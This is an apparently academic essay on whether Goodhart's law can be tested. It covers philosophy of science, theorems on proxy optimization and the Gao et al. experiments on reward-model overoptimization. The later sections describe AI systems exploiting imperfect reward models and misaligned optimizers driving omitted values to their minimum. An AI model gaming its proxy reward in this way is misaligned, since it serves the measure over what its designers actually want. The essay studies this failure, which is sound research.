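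*Euler's theorem under the microscope* mentions the extreme case of monster-barring, the suggestion that a polyhedron is by definition a solid that obeys Euler's formula. That definition would rule out counterexamples, but nobody would learn anything from the formula. Anyone who calls a target a proxy because it failed is doing the same thing.

Restricting Euler's formula to certain solids looked like an excuse at first, but it became informative once mathematicians had a second way of recognizing those solids. They had originally called a solid "Eulerian" merely because it satisfied the formula. *Lakatos as Dialectical Realist* (2009) explains that these solids also turned out to be homeomorphic to a sphere, which means, roughly, that the surface of each could be moulded into the surface of a ball without cutting or gluing. A picture frame fails this test because it has a hole through it,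 which anyone can see without counting edges. Goodhart's law would need a similar way of recognizing proxies that doesn't depend on whether they obey the law.

In his later work on empirical science, Lakatos judged a whole series of repairs instead of one at a time. He called the series progressive if each change predicted something new and some of those predictions came true, and degenerating if the changes only accounted for facts already known. This test is useful for Goodhart's law because the law's defenders usually give different replies to different counterexamples. Someone might say that smallpox counts were not a proxy, that inspectors prevented gaming of a second target, and that the agency in a third case had the wrong goal. Each answer could be right, but if none of them leads to a forecast about a fourth case, the series is degenerating.

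### Laws that hold "other things being equal"

The offsetting-forces reply turns Goodhart's law into a claim that holds only *ceteris paribus*, or other things being equal. Economists often make such claims, for example that a product's price rises when demand for it rises and supply stays constant. The philosophers John Earman and John Roberts use this example in *Ceteris Paribus, There Is No Problem of Provisos* (1999) to show what is wrong with such claims. They point out that a natural disaster, an outbreak of irrational behaviour or sellers' ignorance of the demand could each keep the price down, and that nobody can complete the list. The claim is false if the economist leaves out the qualification, but if she adds "unless something interferes", she seems to be saying that the price will rise unless it doesn't.

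Marc Lange, who stated this dilemma, illustrated it with an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats in *Ceteris Paribus Laws* (2011). A woman claims that she can run a four-minute mile. Each time she fails, she adds another condition she supposedly needed, such as a different track or a different day of the week. It soon becomes clear that her claim never committed her to anything. Defenders of Goodhart's law are in the same position if, each time a target works, they come up with a new safeguard to explain the success.

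In 1995, Paul Pietroski and Georges Rey proposed a condition for using a *ceteris paribus* clause to protect a law from exceptions. Whoever asserts the law promises that every exception is explained by an independent factor, meaning one that also explains something other than the exception. Pietroski and Rey compared the clause to a cheque, which bounces if a defender can't produce such a factor. In a later chapter, *Other Things Being Equal*, Pietroski similarly required that exceptions result from real interfering factors that the law leaves out as an idealization.

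In the smallpox case, the defender of Goodhart's law can legitimately appeal to India's system of searches and rechecks, because it explains the rise in recorded cases in 1973 as well as the accuracy of the later figures. The defender could not legitimately appeal to the unusual honesty of Indian officials if the only evidence for it were their accurate figures.

Earman and Roberts think this test is too easy to pass. Their example is the claim that, other things being equal, spherical bodies conduct electricity. Plenty of spheres don't, but each has a molecular structure that explains why and also explains other things, such as some of its thermal properties. The claim therefore meets Pietroski and Rey's conditions, but it is still silly, because being spherical has nothing to do with conducting electricity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gerhard Schurz showed that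 accounts of this kind also make it a law that a person who looks to the right will see a kangaroo.

Their objection applies to Goodhart's law. Consider the claim that, other things being equal, targets written in blue ink fail. Some of these targets work, but each success has an independent explanation, such as careful inspectors or a measure that is hard to fake. So the claim passes Pietroski and Rey's test, even though the ink makes no difference. The offsetting-forces reply can pass in the same way, without any evidence that making a measure a target pushes it towards failure. The reply is empty without an independent explanation of the success, but having one isn't enough to justify it.

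Lange's defence is instead that people who work in a field share an understanding of what counts as interference, even though they could never write it all down. Something like this may be true of experienced administrators, who often have a good sense of which targets will backfire. Earman and Roberts answer that astrologers also appeal to tacit knowledge when a horoscope fails. They worry that a whole scientific community could quietly change what counts as interference as results come in, and they see no way to rule this out except by stating the law's content before testing it. An administrator can meet that demand by writing down her forecasts, whether or not she can explain how she makes them.

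On another reading, such laws describe real tendencies. Lipton (1999), in *All Else Being Equal*, argues that a *ceteris paribus* law can describe something present in messy real conditions, rather than what would happen in ideal conditions that may never occur. On this reading, the temptation to under-report was present in every Indian health office, but supervision was stronger. Defenders of the offsetting-forces reply probably have this in mind, and it makes their claim meaningful.

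Earman and Roberts object that a tendency can be present but very weak, so its existence doesn't explain or predict what actually happens. Physics avoids this difficulty because it has a rule for adding tendencies together. They take an example from the philosopher Carl Hempel, who asked how an astronomer could state that only gravity is acting on a planet when the list of other possible influences is endless. He answered that Newton's second law refers to the *total* force on a body. The astronomer only has to say that the total force equals the gravitational force, which rules out every other influence, such as magnetism or friction. Goodhart's law has no equivalent of the total force, so a defender who wants to say how the effects of bonuses and inspectors combine has to work it out separately for each kind of institution.

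Earman and Roberts conclude that *ceteris paribus* laws make no definite claims about the world and so are hard to confirm or refute. They still see value in the sciences that use these laws, and regard each law as work in progress, where researchers have found something roughly reliable and are still looking for the exact version. Earman, Roberts and Smith (2002) later suggest that scientists who write "ceteris paribus" are pointing to a more respectable claim, that a correlation holds in a specified population when a specified list of variables is fixed.

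A version of Goodhart's law in this form might be that among the police forces of one country, those with larger bonuses for low crime figures have larger gaps between recorded crime and the crime reported in a survey of victims, provided that the forces are audited equally often. This could easily turn out to be false. It also covers much less than people usually want the law to cover, since it doesn't apply to schools or even to police forces in other countries.

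A defender can keep more of the claim's generality by making it comparative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes laws that require disturbing factors to be absent from laws that only require them to be the same in the cases compared. For example, a driver with more alcohol in his blood is more likely to crash, other things being equal. Researchers can test the second type with a randomized experiment even if they don't know what the other factors are, because random assignment spreads them evenly between the groups, apart from chance differences. The offsetting-forces reply becomes testable if its defender claims that adding a reward to a measure widens the gap between the measure and the goal, compared with similar places without a reward. Inspectors in both groups don't spoil the test unless they are so effective that no gap could open in either, and researchers can ask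 the defender about that in advance.

This rewording does change the prediction, which is now that rewards make measures and goals diverge. That can happen even if the goal improves everywhere the reward is offered. A defender who accepts the rewording keeps a testable law but gives up the claim that targets fail.

### Two laws that were accused of circularity

Some critics say Goodhart's law is not only vague but true by definition, because its defenders identify proxies by their failure. Psychologists and biologists have faced the same charge, and their answers suggest what defenders of Goodhart's law should do.

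The psychologists' case concerns the law of effect, which Edward Thorndike formulated in the early twentieth century. According to this law, animals repeat actions that have satisfying consequences. Earlier writers had explained this by pleasure and pain, but Thorndike wanted to define a satisfying consequence without referring to feelings. Suppose a psychologist calls food pellets a *reinforcer*, something that strengthens whatever behaviour it follows, and her only evidence is that a rat pressed a lever more often when it got pellets. If she then explains the lever-pressing by saying that pellets are a reinforcer, she has explained nothing.

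In *On the Circularity of the Law of Effect* (1950), the psychologist Paul Meehl replied to a review by Leo Postman that had treated this circularity as a crucial problem. Meehl proposed identifying a reinforcer in one situation and testing it in others. If pellets strengthen lever-pressing, they should also strengthen turning left in a maze or pulling a string. The claim that reinforcers work across situations could be wrong, and in some cases it was. In the early 1960s David Premack found that thirsty rats would run in order to drink, but rats deprived of exercise would drink in order to run. Whether drinking worked as a reinforcer thus depended on what the rat had been missing. Psychologists had to revise the law because of such evidence, which would not have been necessary if the law were true by definition.

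Defenders of Goodhart's law can separate identification from testing in the same way. Suppose someone suspects that an exam score is a poor proxy for learning. She can go to a district where nobody gains from higher scores, coach some pupils in exam technique, and give them a second, unrelated exam. If only the first score rises, she has shown that teachers can widen the gap between scores and learning. She can then predict that the gap will widen in another district that is about to introduce bonuses. If it doesn't, she can't reply that the score was never a proxy, because she has already established that it was. The first demand on defenders of the law is that they can identify a proxy before they know the result.

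In the biologists' case, if the fittest organisms are defined as those that survive and have the most offspring, "survival of the fittest" means that the survivors survive. Susan Mills and John Beatty answered this problem in *The Propensity Interpretation of Fitness* (1979) by defining an organism's fitness as its propensity to leave offspring in a given environment, or roughly the number of offspring that somebody who knew its traits should expect. An organism can have this propensity without leaving offspring, just as salt is soluble even if nobody ever puts it in water. In their example, two identical twins are standing in a forest when lightning kills one, and the other lives to have children. The old definition implies that the survivor was fitter, while theirs implies that the twins were equally fit and one was unlucky.

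The second demand is that optimization pressure must be a feature of the arrangement that can be measured separately from the outcome. If two clinics have the same supervision and the same bonus for short waiting lists, they are under equal pressure, even if one happens to hire a manager who falsifies its list. A researcher can measure that pressure from the size of the bonus or the number of jobs that depend on the list, before anyone knows what the manager is like.

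Mills and Beatty's solution still leaves "fitter organisms will probably have more offspring" close to a definition. Most of the testable content moves to statements about particular traits, such as that dark moths are fitter than pale ones on sooty trees. Similarly, if someone defines pressure as a propensity to fail, then "pressure makes failure more likely" is empty, even if the definition doesn't mention actual failures. John and colleagues' pressure towards divergence avoids this problem only because they also describe it by the stakes and the opportunities for gaming. A critic can check whether these predict divergence, just as one can check whether a moth's colour predicts how many offspring it has.

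### Whether the narrow law is the original one

Popper and Flew both object to people who change a claim to save it from counterexamples. A defender of the not-a-proxy reply can answer that he hasn't changed the claim, because Goodhart's own sentence was about a link between two things, such as money and prices. When a central bank targets inflation because it wants low inflation, there is no second quantity and so no link to collapse. Davies says in *goodhart as epistemologist* that the sentence "lost a lot" when people simplified "statistical regularity" to "measure". He adds that Goodhart could hardly have opposed targets in general, "given the job he was in".

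If this is right, the unannounced change of usage happened in the 1990s, when Hoskin and Strathern wrote about measures in general. It's as if someone had made a claim about people from Aberdeen, others had repeated it about all Scots, and a critic had then accused the first speaker of cheating because he didn't count a crime in Glasgow against his claim. The rationale for the restriction also doesn't depend on which targets worked, because people can look for a second quantity without knowing the outcome, as they can look for the hole in the picture frame.

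This is a good defence, and it covers thermostats and probably inflation, but it covers smallpox less well. Goodhart wrote "any observed statistical regularity", which includes the relationship between reported cases and actual infections, and frightened officials could have broken that relationship. Davies treats this sort of cheating as a more general problem than Goodhart's law. But Goodhart's own encyclopedia entry mentions authorities that overlook manipulation to meet their targets, so he probably did not mean to exclude cheating.

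Davies's one example of "pure Goodhart's Law" also shows how the circularity can return. He thinks "teaching to the test" is the wrong name for a failure to test for the outcomes people want. Suppose a school coaches its pupils intensively for an exam and they then do equally well on an independent one. Davies could say that the first exam tested for the right outcomes and so was never a proxy. To avoid this, he would have to say before the coaching starts which exams test for the right outcomes, even though his reading of the law is the older one.

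The narrow law is also harder to use. Suppose a health ministry plans to reward hospitals that treat every surgical patient within 18 weeks, and a critic cites Goodhart's law. Under Strathern's wording, she only has to point out that waiting time is about to become a target. Under the narrow wording, she has to show that waiting time is a proxy for something else the ministry wants, such as healthier patients, and that hospitals could shorten waits without improving anyone's health, perhaps by operating on easy cases first. If the ministry simply wants patients to wait less, the narrow law doesn't apply.

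By then she has a specific argument about hospitals that doesn't depend on Goodhart's law. The law can still add an expectation that links like this one usually break under pressure. To justify that expectation, she needs a record of indirect targets that includes the ones that worked.

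## What the theorems say about when optimizing a proxy fails

The failure of past targets is one reason to expect the next one to fail. A proof that proxies must fail under certain conditions would be another. No case can refute such a proof, because if a target works where the theorem implies that it should not, at least one of the theorem's conditions was false in that case. Similarly, a surveyor who finds a huge triangle on the Earth's surface whose angles add up to more than 180 degrees has not refuted Euclid, because Euclid's proof is about flat surfaces.

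The theorems list conditions under which optimizing a proxy fails, and people can try to check whether those conditions hold for a particular school or hospital before its target takes effect. The claim that they hold there, and that the target will therefore fail, can be refuted even though the theorem cannot. So the theorems don't simply protect Goodhart's law from counterexamples, though they may sound as if they do.

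### Four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant describe four mechanisms by which a proxy can come apart from its goal, and call them regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

The *regressional* mechanism arises when the proxy includes something besides the goal. Their model is M = G + ξ, where M is the proxy, G is the goal and ξ is random noise. Selecting for high M also selects for high ξ, which is why the university's top scorers tended to be lucky as well as able.

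Suppose the goal G and the error ξ are independent. A higher ξ can only make it easier to pass a cut-off on their sum, so the average ξ among the cases that pass is at least as high as the average among all cases. This is close to arithmetic, and no observation could contradict it. The same argument applies to G, so selection can't lower the average goal. Manheim and Garrabrant also say that selection should leave the goal higher than it would otherwise be. If "Goodhart's law" means only this regressional mechanism, it has no counterexamples. It implies that the selected cases will tend to fall short of their proxy scores, but it gives no reason to drop the target.

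In the *extremal* mechanism, the target pushes the proxy into a range where nobody has observed how it relates to the goal. For example, an instrument may measure wind speed accurately up to its design speed but read too low above that, so storms at the top of its scale do more damage than earlier readings would suggest. In the *causal* mechanism, the regulator's own action changes the relationship between proxy and goal. A company that uses wind measurements to choose a site for windmills will change the wind if it builds many of them there. The *adversarial* mechanism involves other people with their own aims, such as the cobra breeders, or officials who know which figure the regulator will look at and make it high when that suits them.

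Only the regressional mechanism affects every imperfect proxy. The others operate only in some cases, depending on facts such as whether the relationship between proxy and goal changes outside the observed range or whether anybody can gain by gaming the proxy. Manheim and Garrabrant's simple models show how each mechanism could occur, but not how much optimization pressure it would take.

### Noise with light and heavy tails

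In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) apply the equation M = G + ξ to a large pool of proposals, such as research papers or candidate versions of a program, from which only those whose score M exceeds a cut-off are kept. They prove that what happens to the survivors as the cut-off rises depends on the *tail* of the discrepancy ξ, meaning how quickly extreme values become rare. Height has a light tail, because nobody is three times as tall as the average, while wealth has a heavy tail, because some people are thousands of times richer than the average.

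Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, allow the discrepancy to depend on the goal, and distinguish four outcomes.

| Outcome | Correlation between proxy and goal, as selection gets stricter | Average goal, as selection gets stricter | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Stays positive | Rises to its maximum | The goal has a heavier tail than the discrepancy |
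| Benign | Falls to zero | Rises to its maximum | Both follow bell curves |
| Weak | Not part of the definition | Stays below its maximum | An evenly spread goal and an exponential discrepancy |
| Strong | Not part of the definition | Falls to its minimum | The largest discrepancies go with the worst goals |

The pattern in the university's exam scores also holds under much harsher selection. Suppose the goal G and the discrepancy ξ are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and variances of 4 and 1. The score M then has a variance of 5, and its correlation with G is 2/√5, or about 0.89. If we keep only the proposals that score above 10, about four in a million pass. Among these, the correlation between score and goal is only about 0.37. Their average score is about 10.5, of which the discrepancy accounts for about 2.1, and their average goal is about 8.4, compared with 0 before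 selection. Selecting on the score therefore raised the goal substantially, even though the score became a much worse measure of it.

The pattern continues at a cut-off of 20, where Majka and El-Mhamdi's approximate formulas give an average goal of about 16 and a correlation of about 0.22. With bell curves, the average goal among the survivors is the same multiple of their average score at every cut-off, here four-fifths. That multiple is positive whenever proxy and goal correlated positively before selection. The average goal therefore keeps rising with the cut-off, and a defender of the law who says that this kind of proxy would fail at a higher cut-off is wrong.

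The multiple depends on the covariance between goal and discrepancy. If that covariance is −1.5 in this example, the multiple becomes 1.25, and the selected proposals are better than their scores. This might happen with an exam that is too short for the strongest pupils to show all they know. So even the disappointment that the regressional mechanism predicts depends on a condition, which independent noise always satisfies.

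El-Mhamdi and Hoang stress that the correlation between proxy and goal falls slowly when the discrepancy between them follows a bell curve. If the variance of the discrepancy is a hundredth of the goal's, the correlation is still about 0.7 after choosing one proposal in 5 × 10²¹.

The results change as the discrepancy's tail gets heavier. Suppose the goal is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 and the discrepancy follows an exponential distribution with mean 0.1. As the cut-off rises to 1, the average goal among the proposals that pass climbs from 0.5 to about 0.9. Raising the cut-off further discards the same fraction of good and bad proposals, so the average stays the same.

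When the discrepancy has a heavier tail, selecting harder eventually undoes the gains. In an example with the same goal, the discrepancy is always at least 0.1, and the chance that it exceeds x is (0.1/x)³. This is a power law, the kind of curve that fits large fortunes. The average goal among the proposals that pass peaks at about 0.92, when roughly 8% pass. It falls to 0.75 at a cut-off of 1.5, which about one proposal in 560 passes, to 0.60 at a cut-off of 3, and to 0.53 at a cut-off of 10, which about one in a million passes.

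This happens because an extreme score now comes almost entirely from the discrepancy. To score 10, a worthless proposal needs a discrepancy of 10 and a perfect one needs 9, and under this power law the two are almost equally rare. Under a bell curve with the same spread, 10 would be far rarer than 9. Among the proposals that pass, the correlation between score and value even turns negative, because proposals that need a larger discrepancy to pass tend to overshoot the cut-off by proportionally more. With a cut-off of 3, the worthless proposals that pass score 4.5 on average and the perfect ones only 4.0.

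El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this a strong Goodhart's law because of that negative correlation. But the average goal only falls back towards 0.5, its value before selection, so the harshest selection is no worse than picking at random. Under Majka and El-Mhamdi's later definitions, the same case is weak because the goal doesn't approach its minimum. Citing "the strong Goodhart's law" as a theorem is therefore ambiguous without saying which definition is meant.

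Before selection, the power-law proxy had a higher correlation with the goal than the bell-curve proxy, about 0.96 against 0.89. Choosing proxies by their track record is therefore risky, since correlation in ordinary cases gives little idea of what happens at the extremes. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rule of thumb for heavy tails is that a proxy with a correlation of 0.9 can safely select only about the top half, and that safely selecting the top 1% takes a correlation of 0.99995. The rule is rough, since it gives a limit of 30% for the power-law example, where the goal actually peaks at 8%. It is also wrong for the bell curves, where selecting four in a million still helped.

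When the goal has a heavy tail too, the outcome depends on which tail is heavier. If the goal's tail is, the correlation among the survivors rises towards 1. If the discrepancy's tail is much heavier, the correlation eventually turns negative, though in one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's examples this happens only once selection keeps no more than about one in four million. They also ran numerical calculations, which they warn may be unreliable, for a discrepancy whose logarithm follows a bell curve. As selection tightened, the average goal rose, fell and then rose again to a new high. If the calculations are right, a goal that has started to fall need not keep falling.

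Selection can leave the goal worse than no selection would only if the discrepancy depends on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that when it does, the average goal can fall without limit. In their construction, the discrepancy averages zero and has the same variance whatever the goal, but its tail is heavier where the goal is worse, so very high scores come mostly from very bad proposals. Majka and El-Mhamdi give an example in which the average goal is 1 before selection and large discrepancies go with small goals. With a power law of shape 3 (a lower shape means a heavier tail) and a cut-off of 100, the average falls to about 1/10,000. With the lighter tail of shape 4, it falls to about 1/1,000,000. A heavier tail is therefore not always worse, because the way the discrepancy depends on the goal also matters.

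Even a small discrepancy can cause failure. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which a system receives a large reward for reaching its goal but must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state. If the proxy also gives a small reward for being at a useful intermediate step, the system gets more reward per period by staying there, and never reaches the goal.

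El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulate a recommender system to show how such a dependence could arise. The simulated user's stated preferences drift towards whatever the system has already shown, and the measure underestimates this drift. Across 100,000 versions of the system, the correlation between measure and goal was 0.8. The version that scored highest on the measure, with 61,099, scored only 986 on the goal, while the highest score on the goal was 56,539. They do not regard this as compelling evidence about real systems, but it does suggest examining systems that change the people whose reactions they measure.

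These conditions are hard to check. Majka and El-Mhamdi point out that nobody observes the goal or the discrepancy directly in real settings, and they call for studies of how common heavy tails are. An independent measure would help only if someone applied it to extreme cases, since a pilot with a thousand pupils shows very little about one-in-a-million cases.

### When the proxy leaves something out

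Many proxies fail because they cover only part of what people want, rather than because of noise. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this with a person who cares about several features of the world and a robot that acts for them. The person wants more of each feature, but resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one means less of another. Each feature also has a minimum value. The robot maximizes a proxy that includes only some of the features.

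They first prove that if the robot settles on a final state, every feature the proxy omits is at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, spend the freed resources on a feature in the proxy, and score higher, so it would not have settled.

That alone doesn't make the final state bad, since the omitted features might matter very little. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore add a condition on the person's *utility*, a number for how good the whole state is. Under this condition, which Neth calls *Compactness*, anyone who keeps changing the world in a single direction will, roughly, either run out of resources or eventually push utility below any given level. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if Compactness holds and an omitted feature has a low enough floor, optimizing any such proxy will eventually push utility below any given level. They illustrate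 this with a recommender system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Whichever two of these the proxy contains, utility eventually falls below its starting level.

The philosopher Neth uses a smaller example in *Against Proxy Optimization*. Two features, x and y, might be happiness and beauty. Neither can go below 0, limited resources keep 2ˣ + 2ʸ to at most 20, and utility is x + y. Utility is highest, at about 6.64, when x and y are both about 3.32. Suppose beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is x alone. Maximizing the proxy raises x to about 4.25 but leaves y at 0, so utility is only about 4.25.

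Whether this counts as a failure depends on the starting point. Maximizing x lowers utility from (3, 3), where utility is 6, but raises it slightly from (2, 2), where utility is 4. An optimizer that starts at (2, 2) and leaves y alone for as long as it can first reaches (4, 2), where utility is 6. Raising x by the last quarter-point then lowers y by two points. A defender who says this target will fail if pushed far enough is right that utility peaks and then falls, but wrong if he means that people who started at (2, 2) would have been better off without the target.

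Neth uses the example to argue that Compactness is too weak. It holds here, but someone who starts at (2, 2) still gains. That gain depends on the floor on y. If y could fall to −10, the optimizer would push it there to gain another 0.07 of x, and utility would drop to about −5.7. The theorem therefore supports a prediction of harm only for someone who knows how bad the neglected feature can get. Neth also thinks that Compactness is too strong, because it excludes every case where there is a limit to how bad things can get. If utility in the example were squeezed into the range between 0 and 1 without changing the order of the states, Compactness would fail, but maximizing x would still lead to the same corner.

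His replacements are two conditions about what people value. *Minimal Balance* holds if every best possible state keeps at least one omitted feature above its floor. Maximizing the proxy then never gives the best result. *Actual Balance* holds if some omitted feature is now above its floor and every possible state with that feature at its floor is worse than the present one. Maximizing the proxy is then worse than doing nothing. In the example, Actual Balance holds at (3, 3) but not at (2, 2).

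Actual Balance comes close to assuming the conclusion, since it includes the claim that things would be worse with the neglected feature at its floor. It is still useful because people can often judge in advance whether it holds. Neth imagines an academic department that counts publications. Its members can decide today whether any number of worthless papers would be better than what they now produce. If they decide that it wouldn't, and the department really would pursue the count to the limit, the theorem implies that the department will end up worse off than it is now.

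Neth also gives a counterexample to the claim that any imperfect proxy fails if pushed far enough. Resources allow x + y to be at most 5, and utility is x + 2y. If the proxy is y alone, maximizing it leads to (0, 5), which is also the best possible state. The proxy omits x, which people value, and maximizing y drives x to zero, but this is the right outcome because a unit of y uses the same resources as a unit of x and is worth twice as much.

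The model also makes the offsetting-forces reply precise. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the robot must leave every omitted feature unchanged, the right proxy measures utility exactly, so every gain in the proxy is a gain for the person. They also prove that optimizing a proxy made of the features that currently matter most increases utility within some distance of the starting point, provided that the robot doesn't waste resources. A person who keeps updating the proxy can therefore keep gaining for a long time. Neth objects that this requires measuring features that people use proxies to avoid measuring. He suggests stopping when things start getting worse instead, but concedes that people may not notice in time.

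### Why a harmful proxy is hard to construct

Garrabrant asked for a simple model in which optimizing something close to what you want is worse than not optimizing at all. In the online post *Constructing Goodhart*, Wentworth calls finding one "surprisingly non-trivial". He says ordinary noise won't produce such a model because, under a wide range of assumptions, the goal tends to be high where the proxy is highest.

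He uses the old story of a Soviet nail factory that was rewarded for the number of nails and made huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. The value of the nails depends on their number, size and strength. If the factory uses the number to decide how many machines to buy, nothing goes wrong, because machines affect value only through the number of nails. If it uses the number to choose a mould, it will pick one that makes smaller nails. In his account, a proxy is safe if the factory's decisions affect the value of its output only through the proxy.

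But a factory that chose its mould at random could just as easily be making nails that are too big, and then a target for the number of nails would improve their size as well. Wentworth thinks that real targets do harm because institutions don't start from random points. Managers have usually already made the improvements that nobody objects to, so the factory can only make more nails by making them smaller or weaker. The target may still help at first, if the factory had been making too few nails out of perfectionism.

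This explains why Neth's two starting points differ. At (2, 2) there are resources to spare and at (3, 3) there are few. If all resources are already in use, so that having more of one feature means having less of the other, maximizing x always ends with a loss unless the world started at one of the two corners. Wentworth's argument therefore suggests checking, before setting a target, whether the institution could still improve the measure without giving anything up. An efficient hospital has more reason to worry about a waiting-time target than a badly run hospital with the same target.

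### When the people measured can change the measure

Nobody manipulates the proxy in the models so far. Gamba and Hennesy's *Manipulable Data, Goodhart's Law, and Credit Risk Prediction* studies a lender that uses one figure about each borrower, such as a financial ratio, to predict whether they will repay. The lender estimates the relationship from old data, which nobody had a reason to manipulate, and publishes the formula. New borrowers can then raise their figure, at a cost that differs from person to person, to get a lower interest rate. The lender then re-estimates the formula from the new data.

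They prove that the formula stays the same if and only if the original figure did not predict repayment. A figure that predicted nothing earns nobody a better rate, so no borrower has a reason to change it. If the figure did predict repayment, the new formula must have a lower starting value, a lower slope, or both. Of these results, this one is closest to Goodhart's 1975 sentence, because it concerns a statistical regularity under pressure. Goodhart wrote "tend to", but in this model every useful regularity shifts.

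The conclusion depends on assumptions about the cost of manipulation. In the version where borrowers either manipulate by a fixed amount or don't, the cost can be arbitrarily close to zero, so some borrower always finds it worth paying. If even the cheapest manipulation cost more than the interest it saved, nobody would manipulate and the formula would keep working. A lender can check this before publishing the formula, for example by finding out what accountants charge to improve the ratio.

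A formula can also shift without becoming less useful. Suppose the chance of repayment is 0.5 + 0.25x, and every borrower inflates x by 0.2. The lender only has to change 0.5 to 0.45, and its predictions are as good as they were with uninflated figures. Prediction suffers when some borrowers manipulate and others don't, because the lender can't tell them apart. Gamba and Hennesy find that when the figure is a strong predictor, a lender may do best to reward it *more* than the old data justify, so that everyone manipulates by the same amount. A regularity can therefore collapse in Goodhart's sense while the measure remains good in Strathern's. Their theorem covers only prediction, not whether the lender or its borrowers end up worse off.

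### How much of the not-enough-pressure reply the theorems prove

None of these results shows that every working target would fail under more pressure. If the discrepancy and the goal follow bell curves and the proxy started out useful, no amount of pressure makes it fail. The same is true in Neth's example where the omitted feature is worth giving up.

When the noise is heavy-tailed, a defender can derive the reply and put a number on it. In the power-law example, anyone who knew the tail could calculate that selection should stop at the top 8%, and a defender who predicted this in advance would be making a risky forecast. With neglected features, Actual Balance proves that pursuing the target will eventually end badly, but it doesn't show when. Neth acknowledges this. He can place the turning point in his example at x = 4 only because he specified the exact trade-off between happiness and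 beauty. A defender who can't do that for a real institution has proved something about a limit that the institution may never approach.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, come closest to proving the reply for AI. They consider a system that knows its environment well enough to find whatever action maximizes a fixed proxy. Because they attribute danger to competence, their baseline is a system that acts without any information, such as a robot with an untrained network, which will probably fall over and do no harm. They call a result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold somewhere between that baseline and what a very capable system would produce by maximizing an arbitrary objective.

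One theorem is that a fixed proxy can avoid catastrophe only if it contains a minimum amount of information about what its designers want. That minimum grows with the number of bits needed to identify one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of safe outcomes the designers would have to specify to guarantee that the system can bring about at least one of them.

How alarming this is depends on the numbers. Suppose the catastrophe threshold is 0.5, the figure for maximizing an arbitrary objective is 0.01, and no outcome has more than a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. The formula then gives a minimum of about 2.3 million bits, or 290 kilobytes, which is a small file. Marklund and colleagues reach a prohibitive figure by supposing that, for an AI that maintains a company's software, specifying a single outcome might take terabytes and the designers might have to specify millions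 or billions of outcomes. The proof treats outcomes as unrelated, so learning that one is safe gives no information about similar ones. They relax this assumption by grouping outcomes into clusters and argue that the requirement would still be very large, but they admit that real outcomes are unlikely to fit such clusters exactly. They have therefore proved that there is a minimum, but have only estimated its size informally.

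A companion result, called Goldilocks' Law, limits the reply from the other side by showing that, however little information the designers can supply, some proxy and some level of optimization pressure will beat the uninformed baseline. Together the two results describe a proxy that helps under moderate pressure and does great harm under extreme pressure, and researchers have measured similar curves in the laboratory. But the law establishes only that such a proxy and level exist. It gives no way to calculate the safe level for the proxy a company actually has, and it leaves open whether anyone could find that level beforehand.

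Smallpox eradication falls outside the neglected-features theorem for a reason that could have been checked in 1967, before the campaign succeeded. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the optimizer always wants more of whatever is in the proxy, so it never stops taking resources from everything else. A campaign to reach zero cases no longer needs those resources once it gets there. It may neglect other health services along the way, as some critics feared, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it to reduce them to their lowest possible level. The same is true of a central bank that aims for 2% inflation rather than the lowest inflation it can get. A school that earns a bonus for every extra mark, by contrast, has no reason to stop before full marks.

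## Laboratory experiments that vary optimization pressure

Researchers who train AI systems can choose how hard to push a system towards a proxy, then score the result with a separate measure that plays no part in the training. By contrast, a ministry that pays bonuses for exam results would not keep doubling them to find the point at which pupils start to learn less. The researchers also name the goal and the proxy before they start, so if the proxy keeps working, nobody can explain that away afterwards by saying that it measured the goal itself or that the real goal was something else. A defender of Goodhart's law can still say that the researchers should have pushed harder, but they can often go back and do so, which lets them test the claim that any imperfect proxy eventually fails.

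### A large model in place of human judges

Companies usually train chatbots with *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. People pick the better of two answers, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. Training then changes the chatbot to score higher on the reward model, which is a proxy for human judgement. Researchers would need a very large number of new human comparisons to find out when a higher score stops meaning a better answer.

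Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this cost by replacing the humans with a "gold" model of 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90% of the labels to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The small model's score served as a proxy for the gold score, which was the goal.

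They optimized the proxy in two ways. In *best-of-n* selection, a language model writes n answers to a question and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning instead changes the language model itself to make high-scoring answers more likely. With both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell while the proxy score kept rising. One question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten answers to choose from, the reward model picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. The language model's average answer scores 0 on this scale. With a hundred answers, the reward model picked one about a tornado. Its proxy score was nearly four times that of "A sponge", but its gold score was −0.34.

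Gao and colleagues measured pressure by the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which describes how far a model's range of likely answers has moved from where it started, in units called nats. In OpenAI's explanation, a system keeps drawing answers until one falls in a chosen set. The divergence is minus the natural logarithm of the chance that a single draw falls in that set, so restricting a model to its best 1% of answers takes about 4.6 nats. For best-of-n selection, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.4 nats for ten answers, 5.9 for a thousand and 10 for sixty thousand. The divergence is calculated without the gold score, so it meets the requirement that a measure of pressure must not depend on the outcome.

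### Finding the turning point

Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fitted the gold score R:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. Roughly, α describes how quickly optimization improves the answers at first, and β describes how quickly the improvement wears off.

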